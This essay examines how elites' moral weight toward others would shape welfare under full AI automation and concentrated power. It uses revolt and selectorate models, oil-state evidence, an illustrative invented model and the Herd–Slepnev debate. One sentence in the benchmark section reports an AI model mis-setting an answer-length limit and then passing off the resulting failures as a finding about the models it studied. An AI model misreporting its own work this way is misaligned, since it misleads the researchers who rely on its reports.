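# How the moral values of a ruling elite would shape society once labour is automated and power is concentrated

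## Why rulers have needed the people they rule, and what automation would change

One of the oldest questions in political economy is why people who hold power spend anything on people who do not. Much of the answer is that rulers have needed things that only a large population could supply and could sometimes refuse to supply. Artificial intelligence (AI) may eventually end that dependence. If machines did nearly all work, including policing and soldiering, the people who controlled the machines could stay rich and secure without help from anyone else. How everyone else lived might then depend on what those few people thought they owed to others.

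A society's ruling group, or elite, is the few people who decide how it uses its wealth and force. In a military dictatorship, this might be five generals who command the army and control the treasury. In a working democracy, the ruling group is harder to identify, because voters, courts and legislatures limit what any handful of people can decide.

### Work, taxes and soldiers

Rulers depend on people to grow food, dig coal and keep accounts, and those people can stop working. In August 1980, strikers at the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk and at workplaces across Poland forced the communist government to accept an independent trade union. Employees with scarce skills have similar leverage even without striking. Silicon Valley companies offered programmers stock options, free meals and laundry because rivals would otherwise have hired them.

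A state that taxes wages and profits collects more when its citizens earn more, so it has a reason to pay for schools, roads and honest courts even if its leaders care little about the people who use them. Taxpayers can also ask for something in return. Charles I of England governed without Parliament for eleven years, then recalled it in 1640 because he needed money for a war against the Scots. Within a year Parliament had made him accept a law requiring it to meet at least every three years.

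Soldiers and police matter most when other kinds of bargaining fail. A ruler can order troops to clear a street, but the troops come from the same population as the crowd and may refuse. In Petrograd in 1917, much of the garrison joined the demonstrators, and Tsar Nicholas II abdicated within days. In Poland, by contrast, the army obeyed when the government imposed martial law in December 1981, and the union that the strikers had won was outlawed for most of the decade.

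People gained from a ruler's dependence on them when they could withhold what the ruler wanted and survive doing so, and economists have built formal models of how much they could extract that way. Being needed was never enough by itself, as medieval lords needed their serfs but got much of their labour by force. Still, dependence gave rulers a material interest in other people's welfare, meaning that rulers stood to gain or lose wealth, power or security depending on how those people fared. A mine owner who cannot easily replace his miners has a material interest in keeping them alive, whatever he thinks of them.

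### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on the economics of advanced AI, argue that AI could remove this material interest almost entirely. They start with large office-based companies and imagine an AI system that does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. Most firms would first hire fewer beginners. Later, perhaps after a recession or a bad quarter, they would dismiss junior staff, and as the systems improved the cuts would move up through management until only the top executives remained. Firms would make each round of cuts because they would otherwise lose business to competitors that did. Drago and Laine call this process pyramid replacement, and expect physical work to follow more slowly as robots improve.

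The end point of that process is full automation, in which machines do nearly all economically and militarily useful work more cheaply than people. At a port, for example, machines would unload the ships, repair the cranes, do the books and guard the gates, and hiring a person for any of these jobs would only add to the costs.

Income would then flow to whoever owns the machines and the things they need, such as land, energy and computer chips. The economist Branko Milanovic, who studies inequality, also expects AI to raise the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, who are mostly well-off already (*Three types of literature regarding the world of AI*, 2026). Governments would still collect taxes, but from companies. In 2022, corporate taxes made up an average of 11.5% of government revenue across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30% of its state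 revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75%. Drago and Laine suggest watching for rich countries' budgets to start looking like those.

Once governments and companies no longer get their money from people, spending on people stops paying for itself. A government that educates a child gets no future taxpayer, and a company that trains a recruit gets a worker who costs more than a machine. The Intelligence Curse, the central essay of the series, rejects the common objection that some jobs will survive because customers prefer a human being. Most parents, for instance, would want a human teacher, but the essay argues that they would have neither the income to pay one nor a government with a reason to pay on their behalf.

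The essay uses rentier states as evidence. These are countries whose governments live mainly off a natural resource such as oil. Many grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse, but outcomes vary widely. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom the essay quotes, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, were each ruled by one autocrat for decades, and later took in slightly over $8,000 of resource income per person. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, the president's small circle kept the money, and infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010.

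Eibl and Hertog argue that the contrast arose because rulers who faced a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's did, bought off their populations with public services. Drago and Laine doubt that this protection would survive advanced AI. A regime that has made concessions under threat can return to repression, and cheap drones and automated surveillance would make a revolt easier to spot and defeat. They put more hope in Norway's example. Norway has saved over $1.7 trillion of oil money for its citizens, more than $300,000 each. But it had a stable democracy and a competent, largely uncorrupt civil service before it found oil, which is true of few countries.

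The comparison with oil has limits, and some of them make the prospect worse. Oil can run out, which gives even a lazy monarchy some reason to develop other industries. An oil state also needs people to pump the oil, run the ministries and guard the palace. A government with AI that could do all of this would have neither reason to look after its people. Some of the essay's evidence is weaker. It cites the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has $24 trillion of minerals and most of its people in extreme poverty. But those minerals are still in the ground, and the essay's World Bank passage gives war and authoritarian rule as the causes. Congo shows that resources do not make a country rich, which is different from showing that easy money makes rulers neglect their people.

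### What the argument leaves open

If the argument is right, a ruling group would no longer gain anything by keeping other people healthy, educated or alive. That would remove one reason to help them without giving the group a new reason to refuse, and people with money often spend it on things that earn them nothing. The Intelligence Curse briefly acknowledges that some help is possible, saying that ordinary people would at best rely on "benevolent charity" from the powerful. It doesn't estimate how much charity to expect or from whom, although these would be the main questions for people with nothing left to bargain with.

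According to the same essay, an economy without ordinary consumers would still produce what its owners wanted. They might want to colonise Mars, excavate the oceans or simply enjoy themselves, and all of them would want to stay secure. They might also want to feed and house everyone else. Whether they do, and how much priority they give it, depends partly on moral weight, which is how much a ruler cares about other people's welfare relative to their own. A ruler who would accept one day of pain to spare a stranger ten days, but not nine, gives the stranger's welfare a tenth of the weight they give their own.

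Under Eibl and Hertog's explanation, a sultan of Oman who cared nothing for his subjects but feared a revolt would still have built the clinics. Their explanation therefore doesn't support attributing the difference between Oman and Equatorial Guinea to a kind sultan and a callous president. The comparison does establish that resource income alone leaves very different outcomes possible, but it doesn't show how a ruler would behave if he also had no revolt to fear.

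A ruling group's values also matter only as far as the group is free to act on them. That freedom depends partly on power concentration, a state in which a few people can decide major questions without anyone else's consent or cooperation. A president who could start a war without a vote in the legislature, the agreement of the generals or the obedience of any human soldier would have such power. Rivalry between ruling groups reduces that freedom. Drago and Laine warn that a state which taxed its AI companies to pay everyone a basic income could fall behind states that did not. If that pressure were strong enough, a generous elite and a selfish one might govern in much the same way.

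Milanovic thinks the beliefs of AI's founders deserve more scrutiny than those of Edison, Ford or Carnegie, because the founders expect their technology to change what it means to be human and increasingly have the political power to pursue the society they prefer. His account of those beliefs, which he says range from utopianism to eugenics, is an essayist's sketch rather than a survey. He still seems right that money is only one of the founders' motives, and that a theory of incentives that considers only money will miss the others.

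### How far automation and concentration have gone

Full automation has not happened, but progress towards it has been fast, at least for work that a person can do alone at a computer. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, a test in which AI agents do real freelance projects and human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's. The 240 projects cover 23 fields and represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, according to *Remote Labor Index*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI. In October 2025 the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

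Most jobs lack the clear brief and clear end of a freelance project, so Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, cautioned that even high scores would not mean that AI had automated whole professions. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, later tested six models on work done by Epoch AI's own staff, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded them by the standards they apply to employees. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and the researchers would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a discovery about the models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported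 a newer round that included the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and again none met the standard.

The Epoch test somewhat understates what AI can do, because the researchers dropped a basic chart-making task once a model could usually do it in one try. But neither test covers nursing, plumbing or soldiering. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, published in his newsletter One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick judged Fable 5.2 "almost" a general intelligence. The definition he used covers only intellectual tasks at a computer and, as he points out, leaves out most actual jobs.

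Ownership of AI computing power is already concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Control of a company can be even more concentrated than its ownership. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, each of its seven founders kept about 3.2% of the ordinary shares, a little over a fifth in total. Yet one special share gives the founders jointly 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while a separate trust can elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. In its filing, the company describes the founders as stewards of its mission, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported, and warns investors that decisions may conflict with their financial interests.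 This arrangement makes the company's decisions depend more on what seven people believe.

These figures fall short of full power concentration, because the five big owners of computing power still need customers, engineers, chip suppliers and electricity, and governments can tax them, regulate them or break them up.

Automation might not produce a small ruling group at all. Institutions change slowly, and Drago and Laine themselves list regulation, unions and sceptical managers among the things that could hold automation back. Legislatures could also spread ownership before the wealth accumulates. Milanovic suggests giving every citizen a stake in the leading AI companies that they could not sell, or nationalising the companies and sharing out the profits. Human work may also last longer than the argument implies. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, recalls that observers from David Ricardo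 in the early nineteenth century to an American labour secretary in 1927 worried about machines displacing workers, but jobs persisted. Jacobs also surveyed 8,234 adults in four countries and found that a fifth of workers would keep their job even if offered up to 120% of their salary to leave. This is good evidence that people want to work, but it doesn't show whether anyone will want to employ them.

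Competition among AI developers is probably the strongest of these reasons for doubt at present. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were nearly level on Epoch AI's index of overall capability in October 2026. In cybersecurity, the best model that anyone can download was only six or seven months behind the leaders. No developer had a commanding share of computing power either. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) put OpenAI narrowly ahead of Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, though the margin of error was wide enough to reverse the order, and the top five developers together probably used less than half of the world's supply. A lead could still open up quickly if one firm's AI began to speed up its own research. Rivalry among firms also protects outsiders only while the firms want something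 from them, such as their custom or their votes, and fully automated firms could compete with one another and still have no use for anyone else.

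## How much freedom a ruling group has to act on its values

A ruling group that no longer needed anyone's work would still face claims on its income, because other ruling groups might try to conquer or outspend it, and the people it governed might still be able to force it to share. The group's discretion is the range of choices left after it has dealt with these claims, and its moral values can affect other people only within that range.

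### A model with invented numbers

A small model makes the point more exactly. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a ruling group has an income of Y and must spend K to hold off its rivals. It gives T to everyone else and keeps the rest. Everyone else can force it to give at least R, the floor, by striking, voting or revolting. The group's moral weight, a, is the fraction of its concern that goes to everyone else's combined welfare, and the remaining 1 − a goes to its own. A group with a weight of 0.01 cares 99 times as much about itself as about all the others combined.

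Economists often assume that welfare rises with the logarithm of income. Each doubling then adds the same amount, whether it takes a family from $1,000 to $2,000 or a billionaire from one billion to two. On that assumption the group picks the T that maximises

(1 − a) ln(Y − K − T) + a ln(T).

It goes on giving until one more unit would matter as much to it in its own hands as in other people's, which happens when a/T equals (1 − a)/(Y − K − T). Solving for T gives a(Y − K), so the group gives away the fraction a of whatever its rivals leave it. If that falls short of the floor, the others force the amount up to R:

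T = max(R, a(Y − K)).

In an economy that still needs workers, with Y = 100, K = 20 and R = 40, a group with a moral weight of 0.01 would like to give 0.8 but has to give 40. A group with a weight of 0.4 would like to give 32 but also has to give 40. An observer who saw only the wages and the schools could not tell these groups apart, because a group's values don't affect how much it gives until its weight passes 0.5.

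If automation raises Y to 1,000, with K at 200 and R at zero, the selfish group gives everyone else 8. That is a fifth of what they had before, in an economy ten times larger, while the selfish group's own income after defence costs rises from 40 to 792. The generous group gives 320.

| Rulers' moral weight | Others receive while rulers need workers | Others receive after automation |
|---|---|---|
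| 0.001 | 40 | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 40 | 8 |
| 0.05 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 320 |

These results depend heavily on K. If competition with other states or companies forced the group to spend 990 of its 1,000 on defence, the selfish group would give 0.1 and the generous one 4, and the difference in their values would hardly matter. The model also treats K as fixed, but in an arms race each side spends more because the other does, and a treaty could free money for both. It leaves out cruelty too, since a group that enjoyed other people's submission might pay to keep them poor, and no value of a between 0 and 1 describes that.

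### When a revolt pays

A floor of zero is a strong assumption, so it matters where floors come from. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) traces them to the threat of revolution. In their theory, a rich elite governs and makes concessions when the poor could credibly overthrow it. The threat is strongest when the poor have little to lose by revolting, as in a recession.

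Acemoglu's lecture slides *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (2026) give the condition for a revolt in its simplest form. A rich minority receives a share θ (theta) of all income. If the poor majority revolt, they always win, but the fighting permanently destroys a share μ (mu) of the economy, and they divide what remains. They receive 1 − θ of the original income before the revolt and 1 − μ after it. The poor therefore gain from a revolt when θ > μ, that is, when the rich take a larger share of income than the revolt would destroy.

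If the rich take 70% of the economy and a revolt would destroy 60% of it, the poor can revolt and end up with 40% of the original economy instead of 30%. The rich can prevent this by raising the poor's income to 40%, which is one way a floor of 40 could arise in an economy of 100.

That calculation assumes the threat is constant. In Acemoglu's model, the poor can organise only in some periods, and in the others the elite gives them nothing. Because everyone expects this, even the largest concession the elite can offer will not prevent a revolt if the periods when the poor can organise are rare enough. Elites have sometimes solved this problem by extending the vote, which is harder to take back.

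Automation would raise both sides of the inequality. The owners of the machines would receive almost all income, so there would be more to seize, while automated weapons could make the fighting far more destructive. If θ rose from 70% to 99% and μ from 60% to 90%, the poor would still gain from a revolt, because they would exchange 1% of the economy for 10%. To be safe from people with almost nothing to lose, an elite would need to ensure that a revolt would either destroy nearly the whole economy or almost certainly fail.

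The slides assume that a revolt always succeeds. If it instead succeeds with probability p and leaves the rebels with nothing when it fails, revolting raises the poor's average income when p(1 − μ) > 1 − θ. If the rich receive 99% of income (θ = 0.99) and the fighting destroys half the economy (μ = 0.5), the poor break even at a 2% chance of success. In the automated economy of 1,000, the floor at that chance would be 10, so rulers who would have chosen to give 8 would have to give 2 more. This probably overstates the floor, since few people with enough to eat would accept a 98% chance of ruin to improve their average income. Still, the floor would fall to zero only if the rulers had almost perfect control.

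Elites can also pay to keep control through repression. Acemoglu models repression as costing a share of everyone's income and making revolt impossible while it lasts. The elite represses when this costs it less than conceding. Voters in a very unequal country would take more from the rich, so the rich there will pay more to avoid democracy. He concludes that democracy emerges only at middling levels of inequality, because the poor have no reason to revolt in fairly equal societies and the rich prefer repression in very unequal ones.

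Full automation would bring extreme inequality and cheap repression. Robot police would need no bribes and would not refuse to fire. If rulers otherwise had to give the population at least 10, any form of repression that cost less than 10 would save them money. They would hold back only if they thought repression was wrong.

Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North-Korea?*, objects that Acemoglu and Robinson infer what a group will do from what would benefit it. Each rebel risks prison or death, while the gains from a successful revolt go to everyone, including those who stayed at home. The slides allow for this difficulty by letting μ vary with people's ability to organise, but they don't explain what determines that ability.

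Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, expects AI mostly to strengthen governments against organisers. People join a protest when they expect others to join, and a government that can read their messages can arrest the few who would start it. Targeted arrests cost less than attacks on whole crowds and anger fewer people. By 2017, China had 176 million surveillance cameras, many of which could turn a passer-by's features into data. Boix reports that researchers have found little evidence that the internet helps people overthrow dictators, despite early hopes that it would.

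The theory also accounts for only part of the historical record. Haggard and Kaufman found in *Inequality and Regime Change* that conflict between elites and masses over wealth drove fewer than a third of the returns from democracy to authoritarian rule.

### The cost of supporters

Rulers also have to keep their own supporters loyal, and *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) uses selectorate theory to analyse how much they must spend to do so. The selectorate is everyone with a real say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs, and he must give its members at least as much as a rival could credibly offer. Cash and contracts go only to coalition members, so they are a cheap way to keep five generals loyal but too expensive a way to keep ten million voters loyal. Roads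 and courts serve everyone at once, so they cost less per supporter when the coalition is large. Members of a small coalition within a large selectorate are especially cheap to keep loyal, because a new leader would probably replace them with his own favourites. The leader can use whatever money remains as he likes, and the theory implies that he has the most left over when the coalition is small and the selectorate is large.

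Automation could make the winning coalition very small. A dictator who controlled his weapons directly would not need the five generals, though he might need whoever could repair or reprogram the weapons. Payments to supporters are part of K in the model above, so with fewer supporters to pay he would have more left over, and he alone would decide how to spend it according to his values. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith also fault Acemoglu and Robinson for treating the poor as a single bloc. A ruler who can buy off some of the likely rebels does not have to pay the floor to everybody.

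### Whether elites would go on accepting democracy

Voters can secure a higher minimum standard of treatment from a ruling group than rebels can, and at less risk to themselves, which gives the owners of automated wealth a reason to dislike elections. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argues that industrialisation made democracy more acceptable to elites and that automation would reverse this.

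He starts from Acemoglu and Robinson's work. Landowners had much to fear from voters, since a government can divide an estate among the tenants and the fields will still grow wheat. A car factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrialists also gained from some things voters wanted, such as schools. Refusing reform also became more dangerous, because workers lived close together in cities, armies depended on conscripts, and unrest in one place could disrupt long supply chains.

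Garfinkel expects automation to undo much of this, since people would lose the leverage they had as workers and soldiers. Most people might live on welfare payments and see that the rich had not earned their fortunes by working, so they might demand far more of the money. States have existed for about five thousand years, but democracy has been common for only the last two hundred. Garfinkel would bet on democracy's decline, although he warns that theories of why it spread are very hard to confirm.

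In *Tearing at the Seams?*, Von Knebel (2026) reviewed the research on why elites accepted democracy and reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause. He points out that countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic, and that Libyans had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007 but still needed NATO's air power to remove Muammar Gaddafi. This is weak evidence, because a revolt may depend less on how many guns the crowd has than on whether the soldiers obey orders.

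Von Knebel puts more weight than Acemoglu and Robinson on mass armies, which rulers found easier to raise when they gave recruits political rights, and on employers' need for educated workers. He acknowledges a gap in the schooling argument, which is that schools take decades to produce results and benefit all employers, so a single factory owner gained little by supporting them. But if he is right about the causes, the outlook for democracy is worse than in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, because full automation would remove the need for recruits and educated workers, whereas it might only weaken the threat of revolt. In an earlier essay, *When We Are No Longer Needed* (2025), he allowed that elites might still provide basic services to secure their own position, but thought it unwise to count on their goodwill for more.

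Boix is more hopeful, at least about rich countries. An extra dollar matters less to people the more they have, so as a country grows richer, its wealthy citizens should mind taxes less and have less reason to overthrow a government that taxes them. He counts 69 collapses of democracy into dictatorship between 1800 and 2007. Half happened in countries with an income per person below $2,500, another third between $2,500 and $5,000, and none above $10,000. In the GovAI talk *Carles Boix and Sir Tim Besley on Democratic Capitalism at the Crossroads*, he put the yearly risk of a breakdown at about 6% for poor democracies and about zero for very rich ones.

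How reassuring this is depends on what voters would ask for. In the model above, a ruling group with 80 left after defence costs loses half its income if it gives up 40, while a group with 800 left loses only 5%. Abundance therefore makes it easier to concede a fixed sum, such as a comfortable income for everyone. It does not make it easier to concede a fixed share, because with logarithmic utility, losing half of one's income reduces utility by the same amount at any income level. Owners might tolerate voters who wanted good housing and healthcare, but fight voters who wanted half the profits or control of the machines.

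Boix is also hopeful because digital know-how moves easily between countries, and owners who can take their assets abroad have less to fear from elections. This may help protect elections but do little for voters, since a government that can't tax the rich can't give anyone else very much.

In the talk, Boix said he preferred a different explanation of why rich democracies survive, which is that growth had so far made incomes more equal and so reduced social conflict. Full automation would do the opposite, and Boix expects it to make incomes extremely unequal if capital stays expensive. He does cite research on all sovereign countries since 1900, which found that high incomes cancel the harm inequality does to democratic stability. But even the richest of those countries needed human workers, soldiers and police.

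Boix also cautions that elections can correct a bad situation only while politicians answer to voters, and he worries about money in politics. The richest 0.01% of American households gave 10–15% of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s and 40% in 2012. Business once backed public spending on health and schools because it wanted capable employees, but Boix concedes that AI companies with few employees might resist such spending. He is not hopeful at all about poorer countries and existing dictatorships.

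### What changes when a leader dies

All these arguments assume that the more freedom rulers have, the more results depend on who rules. This assumption is hard to test because countries often change leaders for reasons that also affect the economy, such as a recession. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of such deaths does not depend on the economy.

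They collected data on 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They excluded the 28 assassinations, which might have had political causes, and had enough economic data to study 57 of the other deaths. For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before and the five years after, leaving out the year itself. If leaders made no difference, growth should have changed no more around these deaths than at other times.

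Economic growth shifted more than usual after leaders died, with a variance 31% higher. It rose after some deaths and fell after others, and the changes averaged about zero, as one would expect if some successors were better and others worse. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and by 5.9% a year after his death. Jones and Olken estimate that a leader one standard deviation above average, or better than about five leaders in six, raises annual growth by roughly 1.5 percentage points.

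Nearly all of this effect came from autocracies. The estimate for them was 2.1 percentage points a year, enough to make a country about 50% richer over twenty years, while the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Among autocracies, the effect was strong in those without political parties and absent in those with them. It was also much stronger in those without a legislature. This fits the model, in which rulers who face fewer constraints differ more in what they do.

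However, the study measures growth, not how well rulers treated people. A greedy but competent dictator may do more for growth than a kind but incompetent one, so "leader quality" mixes ability with values. Jones and Olken also found that inflation changed after autocrats died, but they found at best ambiguous evidence that taxing and spending changed. Those are the policies where one would first look for a change in generosity.

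They also found no effect in the poorest countries, and suggest that the state there may be too weak to carry out a leader's wishes. AI that could run ministries and police forces might remove that limit. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, later tried to measure each leader's effect separately and found few statistically significant ones. Even if leaders can matter a great deal in general, it is hard to tell which of them did, so the example of Mao deserves some caution.

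### What rulers do with oil money

Rulers of oil states come closer than other rulers to doing without taxpayers. Ross (2013) reviewed the research on these states in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and concluded that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. The usual explanation is that oil money lets a ruler keep taxes low and spend more on patronage.

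Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged this whole line of research. Countries that rely on oil may differ from others in lasting ways that also favour dictatorship, which would make comparisons between countries misleading. Haber and Menaldo therefore assembled data going back to 1800 and compared each country with its own past. They found no general tendency for resources to prevent democracy, and most of the 53 resource-reliant states they examined had become more democratic over time.

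Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis on the same data and found that the link between oil and democracy depended on the period. Before 1918, no country produced as much as $100 of oil per person, and until the 1970s a handful of Western companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. During that decade, many governments nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil moved to democracy at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of those with it, and at five times the rate of those producing at least $500 per person. Many oil states did become more democratic, but more slowly than the rest.

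This reply seems convincing for the years since 1980, and the result holds for any dividing line from 1982 to 1990. It also suggests that oil strengthened rulers only once they received the money. Something similar may be true of AI. A government that could not obtain its AI companies' profits would still need other taxpayers, although the companies' owners might not need anyone.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith studied how rulers with income from oil or foreign aid respond to growing unrest. They measured goods that help people organise, such as civil liberties and access to news, in 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. In countries where rulers need the fewest supporters to stay in power, extra oil revenue or aid worth 10% of the economy went with a cut in these goods of about a fifth of a standard deviation over five years. It had no significant effect where rulers need many supporters. Oman's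 ruler paid for public services when he was threatened, but a ruler who fears revolt can do this while also closing newspapers, because services such as clinics improve people's health without helping them to meet or publish.

The finding for large coalitions also fits Norway, which was already a stable democracy when it found oil. A government that kept the money for its friends would soon have lost office, so the share of the oil wealth that Norwegians received is weak evidence of how much their politicians cared about them. Voters can secure a high minimum standard of living even when the state has another source of income, provided they had power before that income arrived.

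The Gulf monarchies are more revealing, because they treat one group of residents generously and another harshly. In Qatar, citizens make up little more than a tenth of the population. They pay no income tax and receive free schooling and healthcare, and the state employs most of those who work. Migrants from countries such as Nepal, India and Bangladesh do most of the country's labour. Their right to stay depends on an employer's sponsorship, and until 2020 they generally needed that employer's permission to change jobs. Some employers have held back wages or taken workers' passports. Since 2021, a minimum wage has guaranteed migrants 1,000 riyals a month, about $275, plus food and housing.

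Qatar relies more on migrants' work than on its citizens', yet its citizens live better. The rulers' fear of unrest explains this better than their need for labour does. Citizens could organise against the monarchy, whereas the government can deport a migrant who causes trouble and employers can easily hire a replacement. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, Kuwait's emir gave every citizen, but not migrant workers, 1,000 dinars (about $3,500), officially to mark national anniversaries. That same winter the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of new spending, largely on jobs, pay and housing for citizens.

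But the rulers may also care more about people who share their nationality, religion and family ties, and in the Gulf this is hard to separate cleanly from fear of revolt. The model can represent such partiality by giving each group a different moral weight. Rulers with 800 to spend would give 80 to citizens with a weight of 0.1 and 0.8 to foreigners with a weight of 0.001, even if they had no revolt to fear. The five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power are all American, and more than 95% of people live outside the United States.

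## Whether slight generosity from the very rich would be enough for everyone else

Several writers on AI expect machines to make the world so rich that a ruling group with very little concern for other people could still make all of them comfortable, at a cost it would hardly notice. They find this reassuring. If a ruler gives foreigners a thousandth of what he can spend, they get almost nothing when he has 800, but a fortune when he has 800 million.

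### A moon in someone else's galaxy

The blogger Scott Alexander gave a well-known version of the argument around New Year 2026, in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*. He wrote it for well-off people in Silicon Valley who feared they had a few years to get rich before AI fixed everyone's place in society for good. At worst, he told them, they would own a terraformed moon in a galaxy belonging to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth.

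Readers objected to the joke, so Alexander restated the argument with numbers in *Open Thread 415*. If the economy grew 100-fold, redistributing 1% of it would keep people as well off as they are now. If it grew a million-fold, which he associates with colonising the solar system, 0.0001% would be enough. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government, so he expects the world to reach these targets. He concedes that people who lose their jobs early may have a very bad time before the growth arrives. He also considers coups and oligarchy serious dangers, but more to freedom and democracy than to living standards.

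Of his two figures for redistribution, the 25% paid in tax is little evidence of goodwill, because the law makes Americans pay it. Voters have a say in that law, so the 25% belongs to the floor. *The benevolence of the butcher* (2023) warned that people whose work had lost its value would have to rely on kindness. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment that taxes don't depend on kindness, since states collect them by threatening force, and that citizens would still have their votes. If he is right, people won't need the generosity of the rich. But if democracy fails, only the 2% is relevant, and much of that goes to the donors' own churches, colleges and hospitals. About a twentieth of American giving, or roughly 0.1% of income, goes to international causes.

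### The debate between Herd and Slepnev

Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, took the argument further in August 2026 in a debate with Vladimir Slepnev, who writes as cousin_it. They discussed how risky it would be for a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly everything, to obey one person or a small group. They privately exchanged statements, then each revised his own to stand up to the other's. They repeated this about ten times over a month and published when both were willing to stop, though they still disagreed.

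Herd's case was too long for the format, so he published it in full as *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*. He argues that someone with absolute power could be generous while giving up very little. Most people give little to strangers, but few give nothing, and he asks how many galaxies one person could enjoy alone. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome under a single secure ruler at 90–99%, partly because he thinks secure power would improve the ruler's character. He admits these are guesses, and he found almost no earlier analysis to check them against.

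Slepnev replies that subjects have usually fared worse under more absolute and less accountable power, and that rulers have desires besides charitable ones. The two disagree less than this suggests. Herd mainly fears giving everyone an AI capable of seizing the world, while Slepnev mainly fears leaving such an AI to an elite. Both would prefer that nobody built one, or that it acted on good values of its own instead of taking orders.

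### How much growth would be enough

The model introduced earlier can test the argument. Rulers with a moral weight of a, who spend a fraction k of their income on holding off rivals, freely give everyone else a(1 − k)Y. Before automation, other people received 40 from an economy of 100. They will receive 40 again once the economy has grown by a factor of

0.4 / (a(1 − k)).

With a moral weight of 0.01 and a fifth of income going on rivals, that is 50.

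| Rulers' moral weight | Growth needed if rivalry takes 20% of income | Growth needed if rivalry takes 99% of income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5-fold | 400-fold |
| 0.01 | 50-fold | 4,000-fold |
| 0.001 | 500-fold | 40,000-fold |
| 0.0001 | 5,000-fold | 400,000-fold |

Alexander's million-fold growth would be enough in every case here, but his 100-fold growth would be enough in only two. If the rulers spent a fifth of an income of 10,000 on rivalry, they would need a moral weight of at least 0.005 to give people as much as they used to get. If they spent 99% of it on rivalry, rulers with a weight of 0.01 would have 100 left and give away 1, a fortieth of what people used to get.

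Timing is a problem even when the final figure looks good. People lose their bargaining power when machines replace them, and the economy may still be about its old size then. At that size, rulers with a weight of 0.01 would give 0.8. Fifty-fold growth takes about 130 years at 3% a year. At 30% a year it takes 15 years, and few families could live on their savings even that long. Alexander points out that savings would grow too, since $25,000 in shares would become $2.5 million after 100-fold growth. That helps people who own shares, provided that whoever controls the machines still honours their ownership.

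### Rivals who give nothing

Like Drago and Laine, Slepnev worries that rulers who spent money on ordinary people would lose out to rivals who did not. Spending 99% on rivalry would be extreme by historical standards. Germany put around 70% of its national income into the war in 1943, and few states have gone higher. But Germany had to feed the workers who built its tanks, and a fully automated war economy would not have that reason to leave anything for civilians.

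*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* assumes that advanced AI will produce weapons that nobody can defend against. A generous ruler who held such weapons could threaten to use them on anyone who tried to overthrow him. The United States has far stronger conventional forces than North Korea but doesn't overthrow its government, because North Korea could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The essay concludes that if a handful of people came to control nearly all labour, a few of them could pay for good lives for everyone, and the others could not safely stop them.

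Slepnev commented that North Korea is a strange example to find reassuring, since its weapons protect the government from foreigners and North Koreans have nothing similar to protect them from the government. This seems right, but part of the essay's argument still holds. Deterrence could let a generous ruler survive without matching his rivals' spending. It would not let him help people living under another ruler unless that ruler let them leave or allowed the help in. An indifferent ruler might well agree, since he would be rid of people he had no use for, but one who enjoyed having subjects would not.

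### The wish to dominate

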